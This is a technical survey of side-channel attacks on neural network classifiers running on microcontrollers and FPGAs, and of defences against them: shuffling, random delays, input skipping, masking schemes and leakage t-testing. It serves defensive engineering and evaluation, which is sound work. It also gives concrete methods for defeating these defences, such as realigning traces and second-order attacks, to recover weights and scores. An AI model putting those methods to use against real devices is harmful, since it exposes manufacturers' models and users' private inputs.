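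When an argmax loop uses a branch, shuffling leaks more than a fixed order if the attacker can read the shuffled order. Repeating an input in a fixed order produces the same updates every time, but shuffling makes each run compare the classes in a different sequence. If a run starts with classes 4 and 7 and the loop updates its maximum at class 7, the attacker learns that class 7 scored higher than class 4. Enough runs on the same input reveal the complete ranking.

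A random starting class is especially weak because matching one score to its class reveals the whole order. Suppose the loop starts at class 5 in the earlier ten-class example. The attacker reads scores of 49, 3, 11, 60, 5, 12, 31, 7, 54 and 20, but does not know where the loop started. If the device displays the label, 8, the attacker knows that the highest score, 60, belongs to class 8. Because that score is in fourth place, the loop must have started at class 5, and the attacker can match every other score to its class. If the device fully shuffles the order instead, the label identifies only the top score.

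Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues saw this weakness on a real 8-bit microcontroller running an encryption program with 16 shuffled operations. When their profiled attack also used leakage about the order of the operations, the version with a random starting point was as easy to break as the unprotected program, because the attack could test all 16 starting points. A full shuffle has about 2⁴⁴ possible orders.

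The same experiment showed that the order can leak even if nobody observes the code that creates it. Different registers and memory accesses on the chip used slightly different amounts of power, so the measurements gave clues about which item the processor was handling. A classifier's scores for different classes sit at different memory addresses, so their order could leak in the same way.

Combining shuffling with masking does not necessarily prevent an attack. *A side-channel attack on a masked and shuffled software implementation of Saber* (Ngo, Dubrova and Johansson, 2023) describes how neural networks trained on profiling traces were used to break a key-exchange program with both defences. Recovering a session key took 257 measurements, each repeated enough times to overcome the noise.

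### What a shuffled output stage still exposes

Now suppose that the order does not leak at all, but the attacker can read every score. Sorting the scores from the ten-class example gives

60, 54, 49, 31, 20, 12, 11, 7, 5, 3

With a scale of 0.1, the highest logit is 6.0 and its margin over the runner-up is 0.6. Softmax requires only the logit values, so the attacker can also calculate the two highest probabilities, 0.50 and 0.28, without knowing their classes. Shuffling therefore doesn't hide the top score or the margin, which membership inference can use.

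If the device displays the label, the attacker knows which class has the top score. That alone gives them as much information as an interface that returns the winning class with its score. Score-based attacks such as ZOO try to reduce the margin between the top two scores.

The attacker may also be able to work out which classes the other scores belong to. A small change to the input moves each score only slightly, so the attacker can follow an unidentified score from one query to the next. If it eventually becomes the highest, the label identifies its class. The attacker could confuse two scores that cross on the way, although each will often keep moving in the same direction.

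This reasoning assumes that the attacker can read the scores, and shuffling makes that harder. An attacker could not combine several traces as simply as Coqueret and Sentieys did, because the readings at the same position in each trace would usually come from different classes. Shuffling should therefore give some protection on a noisy chip, but it does not guarantee that the scores stay secret.

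### Shuffling the multiplications

Most research on shuffling in neural networks aims to protect the weights. A layer usually has many more multiplications than a classifier has classes, so each multiplication can be hidden among more positions than a confidence score can. For example, in a layer with 15 inputs and ten neurons, a multiplication can fall at any of 150 positions if the device shuffles both the neurons and the multiplications within each neuron. By the earlier arithmetic, an attacker who watches one position then needs 22,500 times as many traces, while one who adds up all 150 positions needs only 150 times as many.

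Brosch, Probst and Sigl applied shuffling to a neural network on a microcontroller in *Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling* (DATE 2022). They describe the overhead as low and conclude that an attack on a commonly used network would no longer be feasible in a reasonable time. Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues add in *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) that the device was a Cortex-M4, and that the estimate for attacking a small network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons was about 47 million electromagnetic measurements.

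That estimate is theoretical, but collecting 47 million traces is feasible, since it would take about 54 days at ten traces per second. A determined attacker has enough time to do this when a product stays on the market for years.

Puškáč and colleagues set out to fix the leak from division. Suppose the shuffle needs the remainder of 23 divided by 7, which is 2. The device stores a secret pair of numbers, 3 and 5, whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. It then does the following:

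1. It multiplies 23 by 3 and adds a random multiple of 7, say 28, to get 97.
2. It divides 97 by 7, which leaves 6. An attacker may observe this division, but 6 is not the index.
3. It multiplies 6 by 5 and reduces the result to 2 using only additions, doublings and subtractions.

The researchers tested this on a Cortex-M4 running a small network with layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. A correlation attack on power traces recovered a weight from the unprotected network after a few hundred traces, but recovered only the weight's sign from the protected one after 50,000. They think the attack could recover the sign because most of the fixed values in the test were positive.

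A simple rule predicts that using seven positions raises the number of traces needed by an attacker who watches one position about 49-fold, from 300 to about 15,000. The defence did better than that, and the experiment does not show why. The attack looked for a correlation at each instant separately and did not add up the measurements from the seven positions. The researchers leave other ways of processing the traces to future work.

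The protected shuffle alone took about 2.5 times as long as the ordinary one for 100 inputs and 3.4 times as long for 1,000. Because shuffling is a small part of the work, the cost for a whole network is much lower:

| Comparison | Extra running time |
|---|---|
| With ordinary shuffling, 100 neurons per layer | 4% |
| With ordinary shuffling, 1,000 neurons per layer | 0.49% |
| With no protection | 4% to 10% |

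The device also needs memory for two lists of secret numbers, each almost as long as the widest layer.

Three details deserve attention before anyone uses this method:

- It reuses one order for every neuron in a layer. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, the processor may read each entry in the order 1,000 times during a single run, and an attacker could average those readings.
- The published pseudocode subtracts only when a running total is large enough. Developers have to write this step without a branch.
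- The secret numbers are hard to guess only if the list is long. For 20 items, there are about 2⁴⁵ possible sets, which would take about a million years to test at one per second. The same calculation for ten items gives 18,432 sets, or about five hours. The method is therefore a poor choice for shuffling an argmax over ten classes.

Hardware can shuffle operations without arithmetic division. Ganesan and colleagues designed a small processor unit that splits the operations into groups and picks a group at random each time. On a Cortex-M0+ system, it would add 2.46% to the chip area, 3.28% to the power consumption and 0.56% to the running time. Ten operations in two groups can run in only 252 orders, but using more groups allows more orders.

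They claim that an attack on n shuffled operations needs about n! traces, and so would take centuries. This does not follow, because an attacker can allow for every position of one operation without testing every order of all n. Their experiments don't support the claim either. They recovered 16 unshuffled weights with 30 traces. The rule for one position predicts that shuffling would raise this to about 7,700 traces, but they tried no more than 1,000.

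*ShuffleV* (2025) extends the idea to whole programs, with a RISC-V processor that randomly reorders instructions and can insert dummy ones. A manufacturer can use either design only if it can choose or modify the processor, which rules out most products built around a standard microcontroller.

### Random delays

Breier, Jap and colleagues (2023), in *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks*, add a random delay to each activation function to hide which function the network uses and what input it received. They measured three functions on a Cortex-M4 running at 7 MHz:

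| Function | Average time without delays | Average time with delays |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.02 ms | 6.31 ms |
| Sigmoid | 0.45 ms | 6.72 ms |
| Tanh | 0.52 ms | 6.81 ms |

With delays, individual times ranged from about 3 to 10 milliseconds for all three functions. A t-test comparing 5,000 timings for a fixed input with 5,000 for random inputs detected a leak only when the delays were absent.

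However, the averages are almost as far apart as before. Sigmoid took 0.43 milliseconds longer than ReLU without delays and 0.41 milliseconds longer with them. If the delays have a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds, about 1,000 timings of each function would be enough to tell them apart at the usual threshold. A layer with 1,000 neurons could supply that many in a single prediction, if the attacker can see where each delay begins and ends. The t-test did not measure this difference, because it compared different inputs to the same function.

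The researchers estimate an overhead of 2.8% to 11%, but they calculated this for one neuron in VGG-19, a large image classifier. That neuron has 4,096 inputs, so its multiplications and additions take about 0.09 seconds on this chip, and a delay of a few milliseconds adds little. VGG-19 is not a realistic model for the device, because its output layer has 1,000 such neurons and would take a minute and a half. A neuron with 100 inputs takes about 2.3 milliseconds, and the average delay would make it almost four times slower.

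Constant-time code is a better defence against this timing leak. The average random delay lasts about 44,000 clock cycles, while the constant-time functions by Tyvodar and colleagues take 108 cycles each and leave no timing difference for an attacker to find by averaging. Random delays may still be useful against a probe, because they misalign the traces. But if a delay has a recognisable pattern, an attacker can cut it out of each trace and line up the rest. Breier and colleagues did not apply their method to softmax.

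### Skipping inputs at random

In 2025, Ding and colleagues proposed MACPruning, named after the multiply-and-accumulate operation, the basic step of a neuron. Before deployment, the developer marks the pixels that matter most for accuracy. The first layer always processes those pixels and skips each of the others with a set probability, such as 50%. The traces no longer line up, and the running sum depends on which pixels the device skipped. Ding and colleagues calculated that the number of traces needed to recover the weights would grow exponentially.

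*Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) showed that the power trace reveals the defence's random choices. The program follows different paths for important pixels, other pixels that it processes and pixels that it skips, and each path leaves a distinctive pattern in the trace. An attacker who recognises these patterns can keep the parts of the trace that belong to the important pixels, line them up and carry out an ordinary correlation attack.

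The original code was not public, so the researchers wrote their own version from the published description. They tested it on a Cortex-M4, in the first layer of an 8-bit network with 32 inputs and five neurons, using sets of 50,000 traces:

| Implementation | Weights recovered |
|---|---|
| No protection | 34 of 35 |
| MACPruning, ordinary attack | 3 of 25 important weights |
| MACPruning, traces realigned | 24 of 25 important weights |

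The researchers also recovered all ten of the less important weights in the test from the realigned traces. They had not expected this, but the chip leaked information about a weight while processing the next one. The test was not a complete extraction because it covered seven weights per neuron and assumed the attacker had already found the preceding weights correctly.

According to Casalino and colleagues, removing the branches would not fix the design. Processing a pixel and skipping it are different operations, so they would still look different in a trace. A developer could replace each skipped multiplication with a dummy that looks the same, but then each important multiplication would happen at the same point in every run, and the traces would line up again.

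## Masking the network through to the final decision

Masking randomises the values a chip computes on, whereas shuffling and random delays only change when the chip handles them. The device splits each secret value into random shares, computes on the shares separately and combines them only when it has to show the label. An attacker who reads one share learns nothing about the score. Masking takes a lot of computation because the chip has to compare scores without unmasking them.

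### Splitting a score into shares

To make additive shares of a byte x, the device draws a random number r from 0 to 255 and stores r and x − r. It calculates modulo 256, which means that it adds or subtracts 256 whenever a result falls outside the range from 0 to 255. In the ten-class example, class 3 scores 54 and class 5 scores 49. On one run, the device might hold them like this:

| Score | First share | Second share | Plain sum | Sum modulo 256 |
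|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 200 | 110 | 310 | 54 |
| 49 | 17 | 32 | 49 | 49 |

On the next run, the shares of 54 might be 9 and 45. Whatever the score, each share is equally likely to be any of the 256 possible values, so an attacker who reads only the share 200 cannot tell a score of 54 from a score of 3.

Boolean shares use XOR instead of addition. XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. In binary, 54 is 00110110. If the random share is 10101100, the other share is 10011010, and XORing the two gives 54. Many masked networks convert between additive and Boolean shares, because additive shares suit sums and multiplications while Boolean shares suit comparisons.

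New shares on every run also stop an attacker from averaging repeated measurements of the same input. Coqueret and Sentieys combined five traces of the same logits to recover them. On a masked device, those five traces would contain five different pairs of shares, and the average reading for each share would be the same whatever the score.

### Comparing two scores without revealing them

Argmax has to find out whether 54 is greater than 49. The device can subtract the shares separately:

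- first shares: 200 − 17 = 183
- second shares: 110 − 32 = 78

The results add up to 261, which is 5 modulo 256. The device needs the sign of this difference, which is the top bit of 00000101. That bit is 0, so the difference is not negative and class 3 stays ahead.

Finding the sign requires the top bits of the two results and any carry from the lower seven bits. The top bits are 1 for 183 (10110111) and 0 for 78 (01001110), which on their own add up to 1, the wrong answer. The lower seven bits stand for 55 and 78, which add up to 133. Seven bits can hold at most 127, so a 1 carries into the top position. Adding this 1 to the two top bits gives the correct top bit, 0.

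The device must not add 55 and 78 directly, because 133 minus 128 is 5, the exact margin between the two classes. It has to calculate the carry on shares as well. It splits every bit of 183 and 78 into two Boolean shares, then works upwards from the lowest bit. If a and b are the two bits at one position and c is the carry from the position below, the next carry is

(a AND b) XOR (b AND c) XOR (c AND a)

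XOR is easy to mask because the device can apply it to each share separately. AND is harder. If a is split into a₁ and a₂, and b into b₁ and b₂, then a AND b is the XOR of four products, two of which mix shares from different sides. A masked AND gate adds a fresh random bit r and returns two new shares:

c₁ = r

c₂ = r ⊕ a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂

Here ⊕ stands for XOR. The gate has to work from left to right, so that r hides every intermediate result.

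For this comparison, the device must use independent random numbers to split the two scores into shares. If it used 200 for both, it would hold 54 as 200 and 110, and 49 as 200 and 105. Subtracting the second shares would then expose the difference between the scores, 5, without any masking.

The word must also be wide enough to hold the difference between any two scores. Signed 8-bit scores run from −128 to 127, so their differences run from −255 to 255 and need nine bits. In eight bits, the difference between 100 and −100 would wrap from 200 to −56, and argmax would choose the wrong class. The device has to use the wider word from the start, because shares of 200 and 110 add up to 54 modulo 256 but to 310 modulo 512.

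### Cheap and expensive layers

To mask the sums in a layer, the device only has to run the layer twice, once for each set of shares, and add the bias to one of the results. A neuron can multiply the two shares of an input, x₁ and x₂, by a weight w separately because w × x₁ + w × x₂ = w × (x₁ + x₂). Masking also hinders correlation attacks on the weights, because the attacker no longer knows which numbers the chip is multiplying.

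The weights are still unmasked, and the processor loads the same ones on every run. An attacker with a profile of the chip might read them as they load. Splitting the weights too would prevent this, but each multiplication would then need four products instead of one.

Computing ReLU requires the sign of a sum that exists only as two shares, which is the same problem as comparing two scores. With 32-bit sums, the carry formula takes 91 masked ANDs for each neuron, or 91,000 for a layer of 1,000 neurons. Argmax over ten 8-bit scores takes nine comparisons of 22 masked ANDs each, plus selecting the winner. The final decision is therefore a small part of the computation needed to mask a whole network.

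Converting the last layer's 32-bit sums to 8-bit logits is also hard to do on shares. If every class uses the same scale, a device that needs only the label can skip this step and compare the 32-bit sums.

Softmax is the hardest part to mask. The exponential turns a sum into a product, exp(x₁ + x₂) = exp(x₁) × exp(x₂), but this rule fails when the sum of the shares wraps around. With a scale of 0.1, for example, the shares 200 and 110 would give exp(31) instead of exp(5.4). Even without this error, the result would be two factors that must be multiplied, whereas softmax next has to add the exponentials of all the classes.

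Masked encryption software has a standard way to compute such functions with a lookup table. For each secret value, it writes a fresh copy of the table, shifted by one share and with a random number added to every entry, and then reads the entry at the address given by the other share. For ten classes and 8-bit differences, the device would have to write 2,560 table entries per prediction, and it would still have to do the division on shares.

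### MaskedNet and the leaking sign

In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) proposed what they describe as the first countermeasures against power attacks on neural networks. Their network classified MNIST digits on an FPGA and had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. It was binarised, so its weights and the outputs of its hidden neurons were all 1 or −1. The circuit split each pixel into two additive shares and ran both through the same tree of adders.

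Ordinary integers make poor shares because their sign leaks information about the masked value. Suppose a pixel x and a random number r both lie between 0 and 255, and the circuit calculates x − r without wrapping around. The result is positive 75% of the time for pixels above 128, compared with 25% for darker ones.

MaskedNet keeps these shares and disguises the sign with a circuit designed to use the same power for a 0 as for a 1. On a microcontroller, developers can avoid the problem by drawing r from the full 32-bit range and letting the sums wrap around. But each share then fills 32 bits, so the processor cannot use instructions that multiply several 8-bit values at once.

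For the activation function, a chain of 19 masked lookup tables carries the sign calculation from the lowest bit to the highest. The output layer reuses this chain to compare two scores, after subtracting each share of one from the matching share of the other. For example, if 54 is split into 200 and 110, and 49 into 32 and 17, the subtractions give 200 − 32 = 168 and 110 − 17 = 93. These add up to 5 modulo 256, which is the difference between the two scores.

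A correlation attack succeeded with 200 traces when Dubey and colleagues switched off the random number generator, but failed with 100,000 when the generator was on. The disguised sign was less secure, because a statistical test could tell positive from negative after about 40,000 traces.

Masking increased the time for one prediction from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles, a factor of about 2.3. The masked circuit used 2.7 times as many lookup tables, the small blocks that carry out logic in an FPGA. The paper's abstract gives 2.8 times for latency and 2.3 times for area, apparently with the two figures swapped.

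### Masking every gate

*BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) removes the weak sign circuit by using Boolean shares throughout and building the whole network from XORs and masked ANDs. The paper describes the result as the first fully masked neural network. It is similar to MaskedNet in size and task, but uses one adder for all its sums.

The main danger in such a circuit is a glitch, a brief wrong value on a wire when signals arrive at different times. In the masked AND gate, suppose that r arrives late. The gate then briefly calculates

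a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ = a₁ AND (b₁ ⊕ b₂) = a₁ AND b

Whenever a₁ is 1, the wire carries the secret bit b, so the chip leaks even though the formula is secure in theory. BoMaNet puts flip-flops, which store one bit each, in front of the XORs so that the signals arrive together.

This makes additions slow. A masked 20-bit addition takes 100 cycles, and the next addition for the same neuron has to wait for its result, so the circuit works on 101 neurons in turn. This is why the hidden layers have 1,010 neurons, a multiple of 101. With this schedule, masking added only 3.5% to the running time, partly because the output layer's ten neurons are too few to keep the adder busy. However, masking made the circuit 5.9 times larger.

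Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021), in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, describe the output layer of this design in detail. It handles the ten scores one at a time:

1. The circuit subtracts the new score from the highest score so far, using the masked adder. The top bit of the result, s, is 1 if the new score is higher. It exists only as two shares.
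2. A masked selector chooses between the old and new scores. One way to write the choice is old ⊕ (s AND (old ⊕ new)), which needs one masked AND per bit.
3. A second selector updates the class number in the same way.
4. After the last class, the circuit holds the label as two shares.

When the loop compares class 5 with class 3, the difference is 5 and s is 0, so the selector keeps 54. At class 8, the difference is 54 − 60 = −6 and s is 1, so the selector takes 60. In both cases, the circuit performs the same operations on values that look random. This fixes the weakness of the constant-time argmax, whose bit mask consists of 32 ones or 32 zeros.

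In a t-test, the output layer leaked clearly with the random numbers off and showed no leak with them on. The start of the computation still leaked, because the circuit loads each pixel before splitting it. Dubey and colleagues accept this because they want to protect the weights and treat input privacy as out of scope. A manufacturer that needs to hide a patient's data or a camera image would have to split the input before it reaches the classifier.

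The 2021 paper also replaces the adder with a faster one that takes about 30 cycles, so the circuit needs to work on fewer neurons at once. This reduces the number of lookup tables from 5.4 to 4.7 times that of the unprotected design. A further version starts each layer at a random neuron and adds only 16 lookup tables. The researchers expect an attacker to need about a million times as many traces against this version, but this assumes the attacker watches a single position instead of combining them all.

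### Changing the arithmetic to suit the masks

BoMaNet is large because it performs additions bit by bit. *ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) goes back to additive shares and changes the network to work with them. All its sums are modulo 32,768, so there is no separate sign to leak. The circuit converts the results to Boolean shares only for activation functions and comparisons.

The modulus has to be large enough that different sums don't wrap around to the same value. The network misclassified 35.86% of the MNIST test digits with a modulus of 8,192, but only 1.23% with a modulus of 32,768. The researchers report accuracy losses of less than 0.5 percentage points on MNIST and less than 1 point for convolutional networks on small colour photographs.

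Argmax also has to change, because negative scores wrap around to large positive ones. A score of −5 becomes 32,763 and would beat 54. The output layer therefore uses two searches, both run on shares. The first looks for the highest score below 16,384, which is the highest non-negative one. If there is none, the second takes the highest score of all, which is the negative score closest to zero.

ModuloNET uses domain-oriented masking for its AND gates, in which each half of the circuit receives only one share of each secret. When a product has to combine shares from both halves, the circuit adds a random bit and stores the result in a register before using it. Dubey and colleagues prove that the new components are secure against an attacker who can observe any one wire, including its glitches. The proof covers more than a measurement can, but it applies only to this kind of attacker.

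| Design | Cost | Evidence against attacks on a single share |
|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | 2.3 times the cycles, 2.7 times the lookup tables | Correlation attack failed with 100,000 traces, but the disguised sign leaked after 40,000 |
| BoMaNet | 3.5% more cycles, 5.9 times the area | No leak of the weights found with 2 million traces |
| BoMaNet with the faster adder | 3% more cycles, 4.7 times the lookup tables, 6.6 times the flip-flops | No leak of the weights found in selected parts of the run |
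| ModuloNET | About the same speed as BoMaNet, with 34.2% and 42.6% fewer of the two main FPGA resources | No leak found with 1 million traces for each group of inputs |

All the designs in the table use binarised networks and were built for FPGAs. *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures*, by Maji and colleagues, describes a custom chip that uses masking to protect both the weights and the inputs. The chip measures 0.159 square millimetres and runs at 125 MHz. Masking increased its area by 64% and multiplied its energy use by 5.5, which matters for a battery-powered device.

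The 64% is not directly comparable with BoMaNet's 5.9 times. In a talk on the chip, Maji (2022) explains that his figure includes memory, while the figures for the earlier designs cover only lookup tables and flip-flops. Memory usually grows less than logic. In MaskedNet, for example, the number of memory blocks rose by only 37%.

A threshold implementation deals with glitches by making sure that no part of the circuit receives every share of a secret. For an AND gate, this normally takes three shares:

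c₁ = a₂b₂ ⊕ a₂b₃ ⊕ a₃b₂

c₂ = a₃b₃ ⊕ a₃b₁ ⊕ a₁b₃

c₃ = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁

The three lines together contain all nine products, but the first never uses a₁ or b₁, the second never uses a₂ or b₂, and the third never uses a₃ or b₃. A glitch in one line therefore cannot reveal a or b, even if the signals arrive in the wrong order.

### Masking in software

Most manufacturers use a standard microcontroller and can mask only in software. In *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues (2022) designed masked operations for neural networks on embedded devices. Their code ran about two to five times slower than unprotected code. They also proved that the operations remain secure when a program combines them. This proof is needed because two operations that are secure on their own can leak together if they reuse the same random number.

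Even if a program keeps the shares separate, the processor's wiring can combine them by accident. Suppose a score of 54 is split into the Boolean shares 10101100 and 10011010, and the program overwrites the first with the second in the same register. Four bits change, which is the Hamming weight of 54, so the power needed to change the register reveals the Hamming weight of the score. Developers can clear the register between the two writes, but a compiler may remove that step because it has no effect on the result. They therefore need to inspect the machine code of a masked program, as they would for constant-time code, and take measurements on the actual chip.

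*ARMOR* (2026) proposes masked activation and argmax functions intended to reduce the overhead of these difficult steps. Its published code measures clock cycles for a binarised digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons on a desktop processor, so a developer would have to repeat the timing on the product's microcontroller. *ARMOR*, MaskedNet, BoMaNet and ModuloNET all end with argmax and leave out softmax, so a manufacturer that has to display probabilities would probably need to design its own masked softmax.

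Some chips, including Google's Edge TPU, cannot run masked code because they support only a fixed set of operations. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) describe an alternative for the Edge TPU in *No TPU Left Behind*. They train several versions of each layer that do the same job with different weights, and the device picks one version of each layer at random for every prediction. A network with ten layers and three versions of each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations.

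In the strongest configuration, most of the network passed the t-test and accuracy changed by less than 1%. Model size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions. For convolutions, the chip has to run every version and multiply the unwanted results by zero.

This defence makes the weights harder to recover, but it does not split the scores, so each prediction still produces ordinary logits that an attacker could try to read from the last layer. An attacker who could tell which version ran could also sort the traces by version and analyse each group separately. Casalino and colleagues exploited a similar weakness in MACPruning.

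### Attacks that combine the shares

Masking with two shares protects against first-order attacks, which use one reading at a time. A second-order attack combines information about both shares. Take a secret bit x with two Boolean shares, and suppose the chip handles both at once, so that its power use depends on the total number of 1s:

| Secret bit | Possible shares | Total number of 1s | Average | Variance |
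|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average is the same for both values, so an ordinary correlation attack fails, but the variance differs. An attacker can subtract the average from each reading, square the result and run the usual attack on the squares. If the chip handles the shares at different times, the attacker multiplies the two readings instead.

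Dubey and colleagues tried the squaring attack on MaskedNet, and it succeeded with about 3,700 traces, which take about six minutes to record at ten traces per second. This was only 18 times as many traces as the attack needed without masking. The researchers point out that their test board had very little noise.

Noise strongly affects how well masking works, because a second-order attack squares or multiplies the readings, which amplifies the noise. If the noise variance rises tenfold, an attack on unprotected code needs roughly ten times as many traces, but a second-order attack needs roughly 100 times as many. Two shares may therefore be enough on a noisy chip but nearly useless on a quiet one.

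A second-order test of BoMaNet found no leak with a million traces. This is weak evidence of security, since the test used too few traces to find a leak that any two-share design should have. Each prediction took 122 milliseconds and produced 15 million readings, so recording two million traces took a week. When Dubey and colleagues tested 32 copies of a single masked AND gate, they found clear second-order leakage with 500,000 traces.

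Using more shares makes these attacks harder but increases the cost quickly. With domain-oriented masking, each AND gate needs the following:

| Shares | Readings to combine | Products | Fresh random bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 6 |

Masking is also easy to get wrong. Dubey and colleagues cite research that found flaws in several schemes which had simply been extended to more shares.

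Nobody seems to have shown how well masking protects a classifier's scores from a profiled attack, the kind that recovered all ten logits from the Cortex-M7. Dubey and colleagues left such attacks on MaskedNet as an open problem, and ModuloNET's threat model excludes them. An attacker could record the random shares on their own board during profiling, train one model for each share, and then combine the models' estimates from each trace of the target. Given the attack by Ngo and colleagues on a masked key-exchange program, developers should not assume that a masked classifier would resist a profiled attack.

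Changes in temperature may also matter. Puškáč and colleagues cite *Bake It Till You Make It* (2024), a paper on heat-induced power leakage from masked neural networks. A tester should not rely on measurements at room temperature alone.

### How secure does the masking need to be?

Glitch protection accounts for a large part of the masked circuit's size. Dubey and colleagues built a version of their circuit that puts each masked AND into a single lookup table. It used about a third as many lookup tables and flip-flops, but glitches inside the tables caused a leak that became detectable after about 270,000 traces.

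They suggest that such a design could be good enough. They argue that an attacker can copy a neural network of this type with a few million ordinary queries, so protecting it against more measurements than that would be pointless. Encryption, by contrast, has to withstand any realistic number of measurements.

This argument does not hold for a device with label-only output, because making an exact copy of a network from its labels takes far more queries than making one from precise scores. If masking is what hides the scores, it has to withstand many more traces than an attack with scores would need. The argument is stronger for a manufacturer that worries only about approximate copies, because an attacker can train an approximate copy on far fewer labels.

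### Random numbers and larger networks

BoMaNet's original adder uses three masked ANDs for each bit, so a 20-bit addition needs about 60 random bits. One prediction takes about 2.8 million additions and therefore about 170 million random bits. At 24 MHz, the generators have to supply about 1.4 billion bits per second.

A hardware source of randomness on a small chip is usually much slower, so these designs expand a short random key with a cipher. Dubey's group uses Trivium, and Breier and colleagues report that Maji's chip does too. In the BoMaNet version with the faster adder and a random starting neuron, the random-number generators took up more than a third of all the lookup tables. Using a weaker generator to save space would be risky, because the attack on MaskedNet needed only 200 traces when the network had no random numbers.

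It is uncertain how much extra time and hardware masking would need for larger models. Binarised networks are unusually easy to mask, because multiplying by 1 or −1 only keeps or reverses a sign. An 8-bit model needs real multiplications, masked rescaling after each layer and usually ReLU on 32-bit sums. ModuloNET's masked convolutional network had only one convolutional layer, because a larger network would not fit on the FPGA. Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2025) argue in *MACPruning* that masking and shuffling slow deep networks considerably because they have so many operations and parameters.

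A manufacturer could save effort by masking only the last layer and argmax, which would hide the scores at the point where Coqueret and Sentieys read them. But the inputs to the last layer would stay unmasked until the device split them. An attacker who could read those inputs and already knew the last layer's weights could calculate the scores.

### What the label still reveals

A device that displays its prediction has to combine the shares of the label. It should combine only those and discard the shares of the highest score. If an application also checks whether that score exceeds a threshold, the device has to make that comparison on shares too, and the result reveals one more bit.

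Masking cannot hide what an attacker can infer from the displayed label. The attacker can still search for decision boundaries or train a copy of the model on the labels. If the model is badly overfitted, they can also tell whether a record was in its training data, as Sanjaya and Mishra's label-only attack showed.

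## Testing a protected device and choosing among the defences

A defence that is sound in theory can still fail on a particular chip, for example because the compiler rewrote the code or the random numbers are predictable. The manufacturer therefore has to measure the finished device. The usual method is a leakage test, which looks for differences between two sets of traces. It can show that information escapes, but a separate test is needed to find out whether an attacker could recover the scores.

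### The leakage t-test

Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2011), in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, describe the standard procedure, Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which they developed for encryption devices. In its best-known form, the tester records one group of traces while the device processes the same fixed input and another while it processes random inputs. For each instant, the tester then calculates Welch's t:

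t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average reading in each group, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of traces. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. On a device that does not leak, chance alone produces such a value about seven times in a million.

Suppose the averages are 10.00 and 10.05 and both standard deviations are 1. The result depends on how many traces the tester records:

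| Traces per group | Expected t | Chance of exceeding 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 17% |
| 20,000 | 5.0 | 69% |
| 30,000 | 6.1 | 95% |

The device leaks equally in all three cases, but it would probably pass with 10,000 traces per group and fail with 20,000. A pass therefore applies only to the number of traces the tester took. *Rosita++* (2021), a paper on removing leaks from encryption code, points out that a pass also applies only to the inputs the tester chose.

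The tester can work out in advance how many traces to record. To have a 95% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at one instant, each group needs about

n = 2 × (4.5 + 1.645)² / d²

traces, so halving the difference quadruples the number. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, looked for the smallest differences that let them recover encryption keys from three devices. These were around 0.04 standard deviations, which takes about 47,000 traces per group to detect. Because other researchers have broken masked hardware with up to 500 million traces, Whitnall and Oswald argue that testers should also consider differences of 0.001. Detecting one of those takes about 76 million traces per group, or nearly six months of recording at ten traces per second.

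Long traces create the opposite problem, false alarms. With 100,000 independent instants, a device that does not leak has a 49% chance of exceeding the threshold at least once. Goodwill and colleagues therefore run the test on two separate data sets and fail the device only if t crosses the threshold at the same instant and in the same direction in both. Whitnall and Oswald prefer to use all the traces in one test and raise the threshold. For 100,000 instants, a threshold of about 5.0 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

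### Choosing groups that isolate the scores

Comparing a fixed image with random images can reveal almost any leak, but it does not show what is leaking, because the pixels, the hidden layers, the scores and the label all differ between the groups. *SPARC* avoids a similar problem in encryption by using matched pairs of runs that differ only in the secret key. For a classifier, the tester can build a version of the software that replaces the last layer's outputs with chosen scores just before argmax.

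Three comparisons are useful. The table uses the doorbell's three classes, with the stored logits in the order person, animal, vehicle:

| Comparison | First group | Second group | What a difference reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label, different confidence | 39, 20, 8 | 39, 31, 8 | Information about the size of the runner-up's score |
| Different labels, same confidence | 39, 20, 8 | 20, 39, 8 | Information about the label or about which class has which score |
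| Same label, two losing scores swapped | 39, 20, 8 | 39, 8, 20 | Information about which losing class has which score |

In the first comparison, the probability of "person" is 0.84 in one group and 0.67 in the other. In the second, the winning class has a probability of 0.84 in both groups. If the device displays its label anyway, the second comparison will fail once the device handles the label for output, so the tester should end the trace before that point. The third comparison does not have this problem.

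A test can miss a leak if the scores being compared have the same Hamming weight. The doorbell's original logits of 40, 20 and 10 all have a weight of 2, so swapping them might not change the power use even on a badly leaking chip. The values in the table have weights of 4, 2 and 1, and 31 has a weight of 5. A test that compares a fixed score with random ones could also miss a leak if the fixed score is 15, because 15 has a weight of 4, the same as the average for a random byte. The tester should repeat each comparison with several sets of scores and with the highest score in different positions.

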